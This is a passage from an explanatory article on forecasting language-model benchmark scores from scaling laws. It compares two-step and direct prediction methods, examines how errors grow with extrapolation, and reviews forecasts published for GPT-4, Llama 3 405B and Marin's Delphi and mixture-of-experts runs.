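The same error in loss changes the predicted score by four times as many points in the middle of the curve as near chance. At a loss of 0.75, an error of 0.03 is 4%, about the best that Choshen and colleagues typically achieved for pretraining loss. A loss forecast that accurate can still miss a benchmark score by 5 points.

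The second step can also fail even when the predicted loss is exactly right, because small models that score near chance reveal little about the upper part of the curve. Suppose the test's ceiling were 80% instead of 95%, with the midpoint at a loss of 0.774 (the 0.70 in the formula becomes 0.55). The two curves then differ by only 0.1 points at a loss of 1.00 and 0.6 points at 0.90, which few benchmarks could detect. At a loss of 0.60, the second curve gives 71.8%, more than 10 points below the first. The ladder has to include models that score well above chance, or the forecaster has to assume a ceiling.

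### An average of seventeen tasks

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, tested two-step prediction on 104 models with 0.011 to 6.9 billion parameters, trained on three collections of text. They first predicted pretraining loss on C4, a large collection of web pages, then used that loss to predict the share of wrong answers averaged over 17 tasks.

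The forecasts were accurate for the average across tasks but much worse for individual tasks. Averaging explains some of this difference, because unrelated errors cancel. Loss on general web text may also be a poor predictor of one particular skill. Lourie, Hu and Cho re-analyzed these models' results and found that only 18 of 46 tasks scale predictably.

According to Bhagia and colleagues, the forecasts of average scores across tasks used at least 5% of the target model's compute. They set out to predict scores on single tasks with less compute.

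### Eight tasks from one ladder

Bhagia and colleagues' ladder has 16 models in four sizes, with 190 million, 370 million, 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They trained one model of each size at each of 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. The targets were two OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on about 4 trillion tokens, the other with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens.

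Training the whole ladder took 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, slightly less than 1% of the compute used for the two targets together. By the usual estimate of six FLOP per parameter per token, the ladder's most expensive model took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. The smaller target took roughly 80 times as much compute as that model, and the larger roughly 200 times. The forecasts also required extrapolating in training length, because the smaller target was trained on about 570 tokens per parameter and the larger on about 380, compared with at most 200 for the ladder models.

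Bhagia and colleagues used task loss, measured in bits per byte, as the intermediate quantity. To score a question, they computed the loss of each candidate answer and took the answer with the lowest loss as the model's choice. They avoided the more familiar format, in which the model picks a letter, because models learn it only once they have several billion parameters. The forecasts therefore apply to a scoring method that suits small models.

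For the first step, they averaged each model's loss over its last five checkpoints. For the second, they used about 1,400 checkpoints, smoothed the scores and discarded the first 10% of each run. They also added an artificial point with zero loss and 100% accuracy, which helps determine the top of the curve, where the ladder has no data.

The predictions came within about 2 points for both targets on MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and Social IQa (questions about social situations), with the largest error, 2.1 points, on HellaSwag for the 13-billion-parameter model. On the other four tasks the average error was 6.9 points. The table gives all errors relative to the actual value. The column for the second step alone shows the error in accuracy when the researchers put the target's actual loss into the S-curve.

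| Task | First step: error in loss, 7B | Second step alone, 7B | Both steps, 7B | Both steps, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| PIQA | 2.0% | 2.3% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Social IQa | 4.3% | 4.7% | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% | 4.7% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 1.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 7.8% |
| ARC-Easy | 13.3% | 4.5% | 9.4% | 11.4% |
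| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% | 17.5% |

Both steps were accurate only on MMLU and HellaSwag. On Social IQa each step was off by more than 4%, but the errors ran in opposite directions and largely cancelled, so that success is weaker evidence for the method. The loss forecast for CommonsenseQA was poor but added little error to the accuracy forecast. On ARC-Challenge the errors from the two steps added up. On OpenBookQA the second step failed. Part of that error may be sampling noise, because the test has only 500 questions, which gives a standard error of about 2.2 points at a score near 50%.

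Using pretraining loss on C4 instead of task loss reduced the prediction error for the 7-billion-parameter target from 16.9% to 1.4% on ARC-Challenge, but raised it from 1.4% to 4.5% on HellaSwag. Bhagia and colleagues recommend task loss by default because general web text may be a poor proxy for tasks in other domains. To make a forecast, a developer has to choose the loss for each task before seeing the target's score.

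They also looked for a warning sign that a developer could check before training the target model. Across ten tasks, they found a correlation of 0.82 between the error of the second step and how much the largest ladder model's task loss fluctuated over its last ten checkpoints. They had excluded two of these tasks, Winogrande and BoolQ, from the main results as too noisy. The correlation depends heavily on Winogrande, which is extreme on both measures. Without it, the correlation in their published figures falls to about 0.33. Even with Winogrande, the fluctuation has a correlation of only about 0.3 with the error of the complete two-step forecast.

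The same ladder also gave forecasts for a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 6 trillion tokens. The errors were larger, as expected for a larger extrapolation, but the less noisy tasks were again easier to predict.

### Predicting accuracy directly

Direct prediction estimates benchmark scores without first predicting the model's loss. Bhagia and colleagues tried this using parameters and tokens as inputs, and their average error was more than 30 points. In December 2025, Krajewski and colleagues concluded that direct prediction can work, based on 130 training runs of models with up to 17 billion parameters, evaluated on twelve benchmarks.

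Their law starts from the chance-corrected score $Q$, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. The quantity $-\ln Q$ behaves like a loss. It is very large when the model is almost always wrong and zero when it is always right. If it falls as a power law in training compute $C$, then

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad Q = e^{-A C^{-\alpha}}.$$

A power law in loss leads to the same S-curve if an answer needs several independent tokens to be right, but Krajewski and colleagues justify their law by its fit to the data and offer no mechanism. Taking logarithms once more gives a straight line,

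$$\ln(-\ln Q) = \ln A - \alpha \ln C,$$

with only two parameters to fit for each benchmark.

In an invented example where $\alpha$ is 0.2, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies $-\ln Q$ by 0.63. A model family that starts at a chance-corrected score of 30% reaches 47%, 62% and 74% after three such increases. On a four-choice test, the raw scores, including the starting score, would be 48%, 60%, 71% and 80%. The gains shrink because this curve is steepest at $Q = 1/e$, about 37%. A logistic curve, such as the one in two-step prediction, is steepest halfway between its minimum and maximum, so the two shapes can lead to different forecasts from the same small models.

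To test extrapolation, Krajewski and colleagues fitted runs with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used the fit to predict the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. They left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance. The average error over the twelve benchmarks was 2.0 points. The error was 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 5.6 points on GSM8K. On LBPP, a set of programming problems, it was only 1.5 points, but the actual scores were so low that this was 13% of them.

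A more flexible six-parameter curve, which allows one change of slope, had an average error of 2.5 points. Each formula was more accurate than the other on six of the twelve benchmarks, so the main argument for the simpler law is that it was more stable when the researchers moved the boundary between fitted and predicted runs.

They then compared both with two-step prediction on their own data.

| Method | Average relative error | Average absolute error |
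|---|---|---|
| Direct, two parameters | 2.0% | 1.5 points |
| Direct, six parameters | 2.7% | 2.0 points |
| Two steps, straight line from loss to accuracy | 6.7% | 4.4 points |
| Two steps, S-curve from loss to accuracy | 6.4% | 4.7 points |

The paper gives a higher relative error for the two-parameter law, 4.7%, when comparing it with the six-parameter curve. The size of the law's advantage over the two-step method is therefore uncertain, though 4.7% is still below both two-step results. Krajewski and colleagues attribute this advantage to avoiding errors that compound from one step to the next. The ladder results show that the errors from the two steps can compound, as on ARC-Challenge, but can also cancel.

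The disagreement with Bhagia and colleagues probably comes more from the experimental conditions than from the number of prediction steps. Krajewski and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of at most 6.7, compared with 80 and 200 for Bhagia and colleagues. Some of their small models were close to the targets in compute and already most of the way up the S-curve. They also kept the number of tokens per parameter at 20, so compute alone determined both the size of a model and the length of its training. Neither study tested the two-parameter law at the extrapolation distances where a low-compute ladder would be most useful.

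For other ratios of tokens to parameters, Krajewski and colleagues split the law into two terms:

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

They fitted this formula to runs below 6 × 10²¹ FLOP with fewer than 160 tokens per parameter and used it to predict the scores of the rest, with an average error of 1.8 points. The formula has no constant term like the $E$ in the formula for loss, because it assumes that a large enough model would answer every question correctly. On a benchmark with many mislabelled questions, it will therefore overestimate the highest scores. For programming tasks, they added the number of attempts per problem to the formula and predicted the share of HumanEval problems solved in at least one attempt with an average error of 2.8 points.

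The laws hold for one recipe and one mixture of training text (75% web pages, 15% code and 10% mathematics). When Krajewski and colleagues trained on C4 alone, scores on the code and mathematics tests stayed at chance, and only eight benchmarks rose more than 10 points above chance. They also found that the fits become unreliable below a certain amount of compute, which differs between tasks. The results cover models straight after pretraining.

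### How errors grow with distance

Every method so far fits a curve to noisy results and extends it. Lourie and colleagues work out how much an error in a single small model's result affects the forecast when the fit is a straight line. Let $u_j$ be the scale of the $j$-th of $K$ small models on a logarithmic axis, $\bar{u}$ the average of these scales, and $u_*$ the scale of the target. An error in the $j$-th result shifts the forecast by that error times

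$$h_j = \frac{1}{K} + \frac{(u_* - \bar{u})(u_j - \bar{u})}{\sum_i (u_i - \bar{u})^2}.$$

If five models are at equally spaced scales, numbered 1 to 5, a target three steps beyond the largest is at 8. The average scale is 3, so the multiplier for the largest of the five models is 1/5 + (5 × 2)/10 = 1.2.

| Small model | Smallest | Second | Middle | Fourth | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | −0.8 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

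The forecast multiplies an error in the largest model's score by 1.2 and an error in the middle model's score by 0.2. The smallest model's multiplier is negative, so an unusually high score for that model flattens the line and makes the forecast too low.

If all five results have independent errors of the same typical size, the forecast error is about 1.05 times that size one step beyond the largest model, 1.6 times at three steps and 2.6 times at six. If each step triples the compute, these forecasts are for 3, 27 and 729 times the largest model's compute. Random errors alone therefore grow quite slowly if the straight line is the right shape.

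The multipliers apply on the scale where the fit is a straight line, which is $\ln(-\ln Q)$ for Krajewski and colleagues' law. Suppose the largest small model scores 42% after chance correction when its long-run average would be 40%. With a multiplier of 1.2, a forecast that should have been 70% becomes 71.6%. The error grows on the transformed scale but shrinks from 2 percentage points to 1.6 in the score, because the S-curve is flatter near 70% than near 40%.

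Extrapolation errors grow much faster when the fit includes an unknown floor, the value that loss approaches as models get larger. Lourie and colleagues fitted pretraining loss several times, each time using a different sample of 128 runs at each of four model sizes. The curves agreed near the data but separated further out, because the estimated floor varied widely from sample to sample. Far enough beyond the small models, comparing two designs therefore amounts to comparing their floors, which are poorly known.

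Their example compares two placements for a network's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers passing through the network in a stable range. Placing them before each block (pre-norm) gave lower loss than placing them after each block (post-norm) at every scale near the data. In the extrapolated curves, pre-norm stayed ahead if the fit gave both designs the same loss floor, but post-norm eventually overtook it if each design had its own. The runs could not show which assumption was right, so Lourie and colleagues based their preference for pre-norm on its lower loss at scales near the data and on its being easier to tune.

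A developer can also use the multipliers to divide a tuning budget. For four equally spaced scales and a target one step further, the multipliers are −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 from smallest to largest, so tuning the largest of the small models helps the most and tuning the second-smallest helps almost not at all. Allowing for the compute each run takes, Lourie and colleagues calculate that the developer should make the most runs at the smallest scale but use the most compute at the largest. They have not yet tried this allocation in practice.

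## Forecasts recorded before the result was known

The ladder studies mostly tested their formulas on models that already existed. A few developers have published forecasts for their own large models, and some recorded the forecast before training ended. Their extrapolation ratios range from about 300 to about 10,000, compared with 80 and 200 for Bhagia and colleagues' two targets. Most of these forecasts are of loss, and only a few are of benchmark scores.

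### GPT-4: loss on code and HumanEval

The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

to small models trained with the same methodology as GPT-4 and at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. Here $b$ is negative and $c$ is the floor. The predicted quantity was GPT-4's final loss on OpenAI's internal code, which was not in the training data. The team made the forecast shortly after the run had started but used no partial results from it. OpenAI calls the forecast highly accurate and shows it on a chart, without giving the error as a number.

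OpenAI also forecast results on HumanEval, the set of short programming tasks. A model's pass rate $p$ on a problem is the share of its attempts that pass the tests. For a set $P$ of problems, OpenAI assumed that

$$-\operatorname{mean}_{P}\,[\ln p(C)] = \alpha C^{-k},$$

and fitted the formula to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI says that it registered these predictions before training ended, using only information available before training began.

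The formula closely resembles the direct law that Krajewski and colleagues later fitted to whole benchmarks, but they took the logarithm of the average score, while OpenAI averaged the logarithms of the pass rates. Two problems with pass rates of 90% and 10% have the same average logarithm as two problems with pass rates of 30% each, but the average pass rate is 50% in the first case and 30% in the second. Even a perfect forecast of OpenAI's quantity therefore does not determine the benchmark score. GPT-4 scored 67% on HumanEval, and OpenAI gives no forecast of that score.

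OpenAI also had to leave out some problems because of the logarithm. If a small model never solves a problem, its estimated pass rate is zero and the average becomes infinite. OpenAI kept only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in a large number of attempts. Very low pass rates are still hard to measure, because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 37% chance of failing 1,000 times in a row.

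The test excluded the 15 hardest of HumanEval's 164 problems. OpenAI hypothesizes that the same law holds for them, but could not test this with its forecast. A safety team would like to forecast abilities that small models hardly show at all, and those 15 problems are the closest example in HumanEval.

OpenAI sorted the other 149 problems into six groups by how well the smaller models did on them. It shows results only for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. According to OpenAI, the forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. The formula may partly explain this, since it has no constant term and therefore predicts pass rates close to 100% for a large enough model, even if a few problems have unclear instructions or faulty tests. Sorting by the smaller models' results could also make the forecast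 too high, because the easiest group will tend to include problems on which those models did unusually well.

Outsiders can check little of this. OpenAI withholds GPT-4's size, training compute, data and training method, and its charts give compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. It also published the forecasts together with the results, so the only evidence that it made them beforehand is its own statement. OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for more capabilities before future large training runs began. It acknowledged that some capabilities remained hard to predict and gave the example of hindsight neglect, a task on which performance had fallen with scale among smaller models.

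### Llama 3 405B and ARC-Challenge

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a forecast for a model with 405 billion parameters. Meta first trained models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters, using between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP each. At each compute budget it trained several sizes, fitted a parabola to their losses, and took the lowest point as the best size for that budget. Extending the trend to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP suggested a model with 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion training tokens. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter model on 15.6 trillion tokens.

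Meta used two-step prediction for the benchmark forecast. It first fitted a line relating training compute to the loss on the correct answers of ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, using only the best small model at each compute budget. The extrapolation ratio for this step is 3,800. Meta then fitted an S-curve from that loss to accuracy, adding the older Llama 2 models to the data. The 405-billion-parameter model used almost 50 times as much compute as the largest Llama 2 model, so the second step extrapolated much less far than the first.

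Small models provide little data on the upper part of the S-curve, so the forecast also uses Llama 2 models. This assumes that Llama 2 and Llama 3 models have the same accuracy at the same loss, although Meta trained them on different mixtures of text. The two generations also split text into tokens differently, so their losses per token are not directly comparable. On a sample of English text, a token covers 3.94 characters on average in Llama 3 and 3.17 in Llama 2, so an answer of the same length has about a fifth fewer tokens in Llama 3. Meta normalised the losses, which can correct for answer length but not for what the models learned from different text.

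The forecast was slightly too low, though Meta does not state the gap in points. The target was also easy to predict. After post-training, the 405-billion-parameter model scored 96.9% on ARC-Challenge and Meta's 70-billion-parameter model scored 94.8%, so using the smaller model's score as the forecast would have been 2.1 points off. This shows how little scores vary near the ceiling, although it is not a fair comparison of methods, because the 70-billion-parameter model used far more compute than any in Meta's ladder. On the invented four-choice test in the previous section, predicting a loss of 0.33 when the actual loss is 0.30 is a 10% error in the loss but changes the accuracy by only 0.3 points.

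Meta does not show that it fixed the forecast in advance. It says the method makes it possible to predict the score before pretraining starts, but that is true of any fit that uses only earlier models. It does not date the forecast or mention registering it. Meta could have chosen which older models to include, or how to normalise the loss, after seeing the result. Nothing suggests that it did, but the forecast can only count as a back-test. Meta also writes about forecasting several benchmarks but shows a forecast for only one, although its main results table has 16 rows of scores.

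### Delphi: a registered loss and three benchmarks

The Marin project develops its models in public. Its Delphi suite ranges from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP, and a single recipe sets each model's configuration from its compute budget. All else equal, the recipe roughly halves the learning rate for every tenfold increase in training tokens. Such a rule leaves the developer few decisions to make at the largest scale, where a badly chosen setting could make the forecast wrong.

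Marin pre-registered a forecast of the final loss of the largest model, which has 25 billion parameters. The extrapolation ratio was about 300, and the actual loss was within 0.2% of the forecast. Choshen and colleagues' typical best error was 4%, though their model families were often much less uniform. The gap looks wider in units of compute. If loss is proportional to $C^{-0.05}$, as Kaplan and colleagues found, a 0.2% error in loss is equivalent to an error of about 4% in compute, and a 4% error in loss to a factor of 2.2 in compute. Both compute errors would be larger if the loss were already close to a floor.

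This accuracy depends on the size of the largest runs used in the fit. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, a web page that reuses the suite to study a later phase of training, lets readers remove the largest of the small runs from the fit. Doing so worsens the loss predictions for the held-out runs at 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP, and removing more runs makes the fit break down.

Marin also forecasts scores on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K in two steps. It first predicts the log-probabilities of the answer choices for multiple-choice tests, or bits per byte for tests where the model writes its answer. It then uses an S-curve to convert that prediction into a score. Marin fits the curve to models from outside the Delphi suite because Delphi's small models score near chance.

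Marin bases the second step entirely on other models, whereas Meta added older models to its own ladder. Marin's benchmark forecasts therefore combine the two approaches to predicting a family's scores. The first step uses Delphi's small models to predict the large one, and the second assumes that Delphi has the same relation between loss and score as the models in the pool. If the second step misses, it could be because Delphi differs from those models, even if its own scaling is regular.

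Marin calls only the loss forecast pre-registered. It says that the same process forecasts the three benchmarks, but does not say that it registered those forecasts, and the model card lists neither predicted nor actual scores. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, writes that Delphi's scaling laws predict the "performance" of models 300 times larger within 0.2%, but the model card gives that figure only for loss.

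### Marin's mixture-of-experts runs

Marin's next registered forecast was for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only 16 billion of its 129 billion parameters for each token. Training took 10²³ FLOP, the same as for the largest Delphi model. Liang (2026) gives the registered loss as 2.252 in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*. Hall reports that the run finished within 1% of the forecast, and a summary published with a repost of Liang's announcement says that it beat the forecast. If both are right, the final loss was between about 2.23 and 2.25.

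A 1% error in loss is good by Choshen and colleagues' standard, but it is five times Delphi's error. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent, it is equivalent to an error of about 22% in compute.

The mixture-of-experts run also shows why a registered forecast needs a ladder of smaller models built with the target's own recipe. Hall credits the new design with a theoretical speedup of 6.7 times over the dense Delphi recipe, though Marin achieved only 3.6 times on its hardware. If the dense recipe would need 6.7 times the compute to reach the same loss, a law fitted to Delphi's dense models would have predicted a loss up to about 10% too high for the new model. At the same amount of compute, that law was accurate to within 0.2% for models built like Delphi.

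In August 2026, Marin started a much larger run, with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and 18 trillion training tokens. The usual estimate of six FLOP per active parameter per token gives about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 25 times as much as the previous run. Open Athena, the organisation that Marin belongs to, announced in *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) that the project had publicly predicted the model's score on Paloma, a standard benchmark. Paloma measures how well a model predicts text from many different sources, so this too is a forecast of loss.

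Hall wrote in early September, with most of the run still to come, that it was going as predicted. Pretraining finished on 5 November, according to *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026). During the run, the team changed the mix of training data and lengthened the passages the model reads at once from about 4,000 tokens to about 65,000. Either change can shift the loss, so a forecast fixed at the start cleanly tests the scaling law only if it allowed for both. Otherwise, the changes could cause a miss, or the forecast could be right only because two errors cancelled out.

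### Why an accurate loss forecast is not enough

Loss on a single task is usually harder to predict than pretraining loss. Bhagia and colleagues' predictions of task loss were off by up to 13.3%, while Marin's prediction of Delphi's pretraining loss was off by 0.2%. If a developer could predict the loss on a benchmark's correct answers as accurately as Marin did pretraining loss, the error would change the predicted accuracy by about 0.3 points at the steepest point of the invented four-choice test, a difference few users would notice.

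*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the unpredictability of multiple-choice scores to the probability that models give to the wrong choices. A small model might give the right answer a probability of 10% and the most probable wrong answer 8%, while a larger model gives them 15% and 20%. The larger model has a lower loss on the right answer (1.90 instead of 2.30), as a scaling law would predict, but it gets the question wrong while the small model gets it right. A forecaster therefore has to predict how both probabilities change for every question.

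OpenAI's own figures show that models with similar pretraining loss can differ widely in usefulness. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare models by perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the pretraining loss, and published the company's internal measurements. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity although they are almost three years apart, and attributes the progress between them almost entirely to post-training and the shift to reasoning models. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI changed its tokenizer in between and measured perplexity on a small amount of text. Even so, a forecaster who knew GPT-5.2's exact pretraining loss in 2023 would have had little reason to expect a better model than GPT-4.

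In the same post, thezvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who objects that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of perplexity. Taken literally, this is too strong, since OpenAI forecast pass rates on most of HumanEval. But it is a fair objection to treating loss forecasts as evidence about abilities that nobody has tried to forecast.

### Which forecasts become public

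The table lists the completed forecasts, with the three Delphi benchmarks in one row.

| Forecast | Extrapolation ratio | Published result | Evidence that it came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, loss on internal code | about 10,000 | Accurate on a chart | OpenAI's statement |
| GPT-4, HumanEval without the 15 hardest problems | about 1,000 | Accurate on the group shown, too high on the easiest | OpenAI's statement |
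| Llama 3 405B, ARC-Challenge | 3,800 for loss, almost 50 for accuracy | Slightly too low | None |
| Delphi 25B, pretraining loss | about 300 | Within 0.2% | Pre-registered |
| Delphi, MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K | about 300 for the first step | No scores on the model card | None on the model card |
| Marin 129B, pretraining loss | – | Within 1% of 2.252 | Pre-registered |

Only the HumanEval row has a benchmark, a reported result and a claim that the forecast was registered in advance. For that row, OpenAI predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate on a selected set of problems, rather than the overall score. Both forecasts with a percentage error are of loss.

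Developers also choose which forecasts to publish. Suppose that many of them forecast a benchmark score, that their errors are random with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that they publish only the forecasts that came within 2 points. They would publish about three in ten forecasts, and readers would see an average error of about 1 point when the average over all the forecasts was 4. Nobody outside the companies knows how many forecasts OpenAI or Meta made but did not publish, so the published successes can show that an accurate forecast is possible but not how often one occurs. Marin avoids much of this problem because it posts its prediction while the model is still in training and so cannot quietly drop a forecast that fails.

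A developer can also use a ladder without forecasting any score. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a ladder of eight model sizes, from 365 million to 35.6 billion active parameters, which the company used to choose between designs. It fitted a scaling law to a baseline design and then calculated how much more training the baseline would need to match each alternative, in most cases on a combined measure of loss. One alternative came out 3% more efficient than the baseline per FLOP but 18% less efficient per hour of training. Such comparisons are easier than forecasting a score, because an error that affects both designs equally does not change their ranking.

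None of the three companies gave an interval for the forecasts or comparisons described here, so a reader cannot tell whether a miss such as GPT-4's on the easiest problems was within the expected range. Standard confidence intervals might not have helped. In *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use a simulation based on Pythia-like data to show that these intervals contain the true loss too rarely when the forecast goes beyond the compute range of the fit.

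The forecasts also cover only four benchmarks, and the strongest models of 2024 already scored close to the ceiling on all of them. After post-training, Llama 3 405B scored 87.3% on MMLU, 89.0% on HumanEval, 96.8% on GSM8K and 96.9% on ARC-Challenge. Three of the four test school or academic knowledge and arithmetic, and HumanEval tests the writing of single short functions. A developer deciding on a training run today would want forecasts for much longer tasks, such as finding and fixing a fault in a large program, but none of these forecasts covers one.

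## Testing whether a family fits a trend shared with other families

An outsider without a series of small models can still check whether a new family follows the trend in other families' public scores. If it does, the outsider can forecast its scores from training compute alone. If the family stays a constant distance above or below the trend, one scored model from it may be enough to correct the forecast. If its scores also rise with compute at a different rate, the outsider needs several scored models.

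### Building the trend from public models

A forecaster first collects scores that were all measured the same way. Ruan and colleagues took most of theirs from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models tested on the same questions, and ran missing tests themselves under the same rules. They estimated training compute from published model sizes and token counts. The forecaster then fits one curve through all the models and examines each family's residuals, the gaps between actual and fitted scores. Finally, the forecaster hides a whole family, refits the curve and predicts the hidden scores. Hiding single models at random makes the test too easy, because other models from the same family remain in the fit and show whether that family tends to score above the curve.

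Five models from the table show how large the residuals can be.

| Model | Training compute (10²² FLOP) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| OPT 66B | 7.1 | 27.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 8.4 | 43.8% |
| Qwen 7B | 10.1 | 59.8% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 10.6 | 31.1% |
| Yi 6B | 10.8 | 64.1% |

A curve that depends on compute alone predicts similar scores for all five, so it must miss at least one by about 15 points. Part of the spread comes from how the developers divided their compute between model size and training data. OPT 66B was trained on fewer than 3 tokens per parameter, compared with 500 for Yi 6B. CodeLlama 7B is a Llama 2 model that Meta trained further on code, which raised its HumanEval score from 13% to 34% while its MMLU score fell by 13 points.

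### Why three to five sizes seldom settle a slope

The next table gives each family's own slope on MMLU, estimated from the same data, for the eight general-purpose families whose smallest model scored above 35%. The slope is the gain in log-odds (the logit of the chance-corrected score) from the smallest to the largest model, divided by the number of tenfold increases in compute between them.

| Family | Compute, smallest to largest (10²² FLOP) | MMLU | Log-odds per tenfold compute |
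|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 7.2 to 25 | 41.8% to 66.0% | 2.6 |
| Llama | 4.0 to 55 | 35.7% to 63.9% | 1.6 |
| Llama 2 | 8.4 to 84 | 43.8% to 69.8% | 1.5 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.7 to 130 | 39.4% to 77.2% | 1.0 |
| Yi | 11 to 61 | 64.1% to 76.4% | 0.9 |
| Qwen | 10 to 130 | 59.8% to 77.4% | 0.9 |
| Llama 3 | 72 to 630 | 66.5% to 79.2% | 0.8 |
| Phi | 0.1 to 2.3 | 43.9% to 57.9% | 0.7 |

The slopes differ by a factor of four. MMLU has too many questions for sampling noise to explain that, but the families may not actually scale at different rates. The three steepest slopes belong to families that start below 45%, so the logistic curve may have the wrong shape near chance. Gemma's slope is estimated from two models whose compute differs by only a factor of 3.5.

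A family's own line can also forecast badly when it is extended only slightly beyond the fitted models. The four original Llama models score 35.7%, 47.6%, 58.5% and 63.9%. A straight line in log-odds fits the first three well, with an R² of 0.91 (it explains 91% of their variance). For the fourth model, which used twice the compute of the third, the line predicts 70.2%, which is 6.3 points too high. Predicting the same score as the third model would have been off by 5.5 points.

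Adding more model sizes improves the estimate of a family's slope only slowly. Suppose a family's models scatter around their line by 0.2 log-odds, or about 5 points in the middle of the curve. With five sizes spread evenly over a factor of ten in compute, the standard error of the slope is about 0.25 log-odds per tenfold increase in compute. Because the forecaster has to estimate the scatter from the same five models, the 95% interval widens to about ±0.8. If the true slope is 0.8, the data are compatible with anything from no improvement to twice the true rate. With three sizes, the interval is about ±3.6, which rules out almost nothing. The case for borrowing a slope from other families is therefore strong, provided the families share one.

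### Expressing a family's lead as extra compute

Suppose the shared trend rises by 0.8 log-odds for every tenfold increase in compute, and a family lies 0.4 log-odds above it at every size. A family on the trend would need 10^(0.4/0.8), or about 3.2, times as much compute to match that family's performance.

This family is Family 1 in the table. Family 2 matches the trend at 10²² FLOP, but its score rises by 1.2 log-odds with each tenfold increase in compute. Each multiple is the compute an ordinary family would need to reach the same score, divided by the compute the listed family used.

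| Training compute (FLOP) | Shared trend | Family 1 | Multiple | Family 2 | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 31% | 40% | 3.2 | 31% | 1 |
| 10²³ | 50% | 60% | 3.2 | 60% | 3.2 |
| 10²⁴ | 69% | 77% | 3.2 | 83% | 10 |

The two families are indistinguishable at 10²³ FLOP. A forecaster who saw only those two models and applied the multiple of 3.2 to both would predict 77% for each at 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 6 points too low for Family 2.

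In general, let the shared trend be $\alpha + \beta \log_{10} C$ and the family's line $\alpha_f + \beta_f \log_{10} C$. The multiple $k$ satisfies

$$\log_{10} k = \frac{(\alpha_f - \alpha) + (\beta_f - \beta)\log_{10} C}{\beta}.$$

It is the same at every size only if $\beta_f = \beta$. For Family 2, it grows in proportion to the square root of compute, so a single number describes the family at only one scale.

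Ruan and colleagues use a multiple of this kind to put every model on one axis, converting each model's performance into the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match it. On MMLU, using a line through the smallest and largest Llama 2 models, Qwen 7B performs like a Llama 2 model trained with 3.6 times as much compute, but Qwen 72B performs like one trained with only 1.3 times as much. The second figure is less certain because it requires extending the line to about twice the compute of the largest Llama 2 model.

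The multiple can also differ between benchmarks. Microsoft's Phi-1.5 matches Llama 2 7B on MMLU with 1/72 of the compute. On HumanEval it scores 34%, while Llama 2 70B scores 30% with about 700 times as much compute. On HellaSwag it is 14 points behind Llama 2 7B. Ruan and colleagues call Phi an outlier in efficiency and note that its compute figure leaves out the compute used to generate its synthetic training text. Including it would shrink all the multiples but could not explain why they differ so much between benchmarks. The choice of training text probably explains the differences, perhaps partly because some of the text resembles the tests.

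### Observational scaling laws

A method that allows for such differences needs more than one number per model. In their work on observational scaling laws, Ruan and colleagues describe each model by a few capabilities, which they extract from its scores on ordinary benchmarks. Their main analysis covers 77 base models from 21 families, and they also collected instruction-tuned models, for a total of about 100.

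Ruan and colleagues first applied principal component analysis to the base models' scores on eight benchmarks. This technique finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models, then the weighted sum that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component accounts for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three for about 97%. The first is a weighted average of all the benchmarks, which they interpret as general capability. They interpret the second, which gives most weight to mathematics and code, as reasoning, and the third as programming.

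Write $S_m$ for the three component values of model $m$. The hypothesis has two parts. Within a family $f$, each component rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f.$$

A common S-curve then converts the components into the score $Q_m$ on any other task:

$$\operatorname{logit}(Q_m) \approx w \cdot S_m + c.$$

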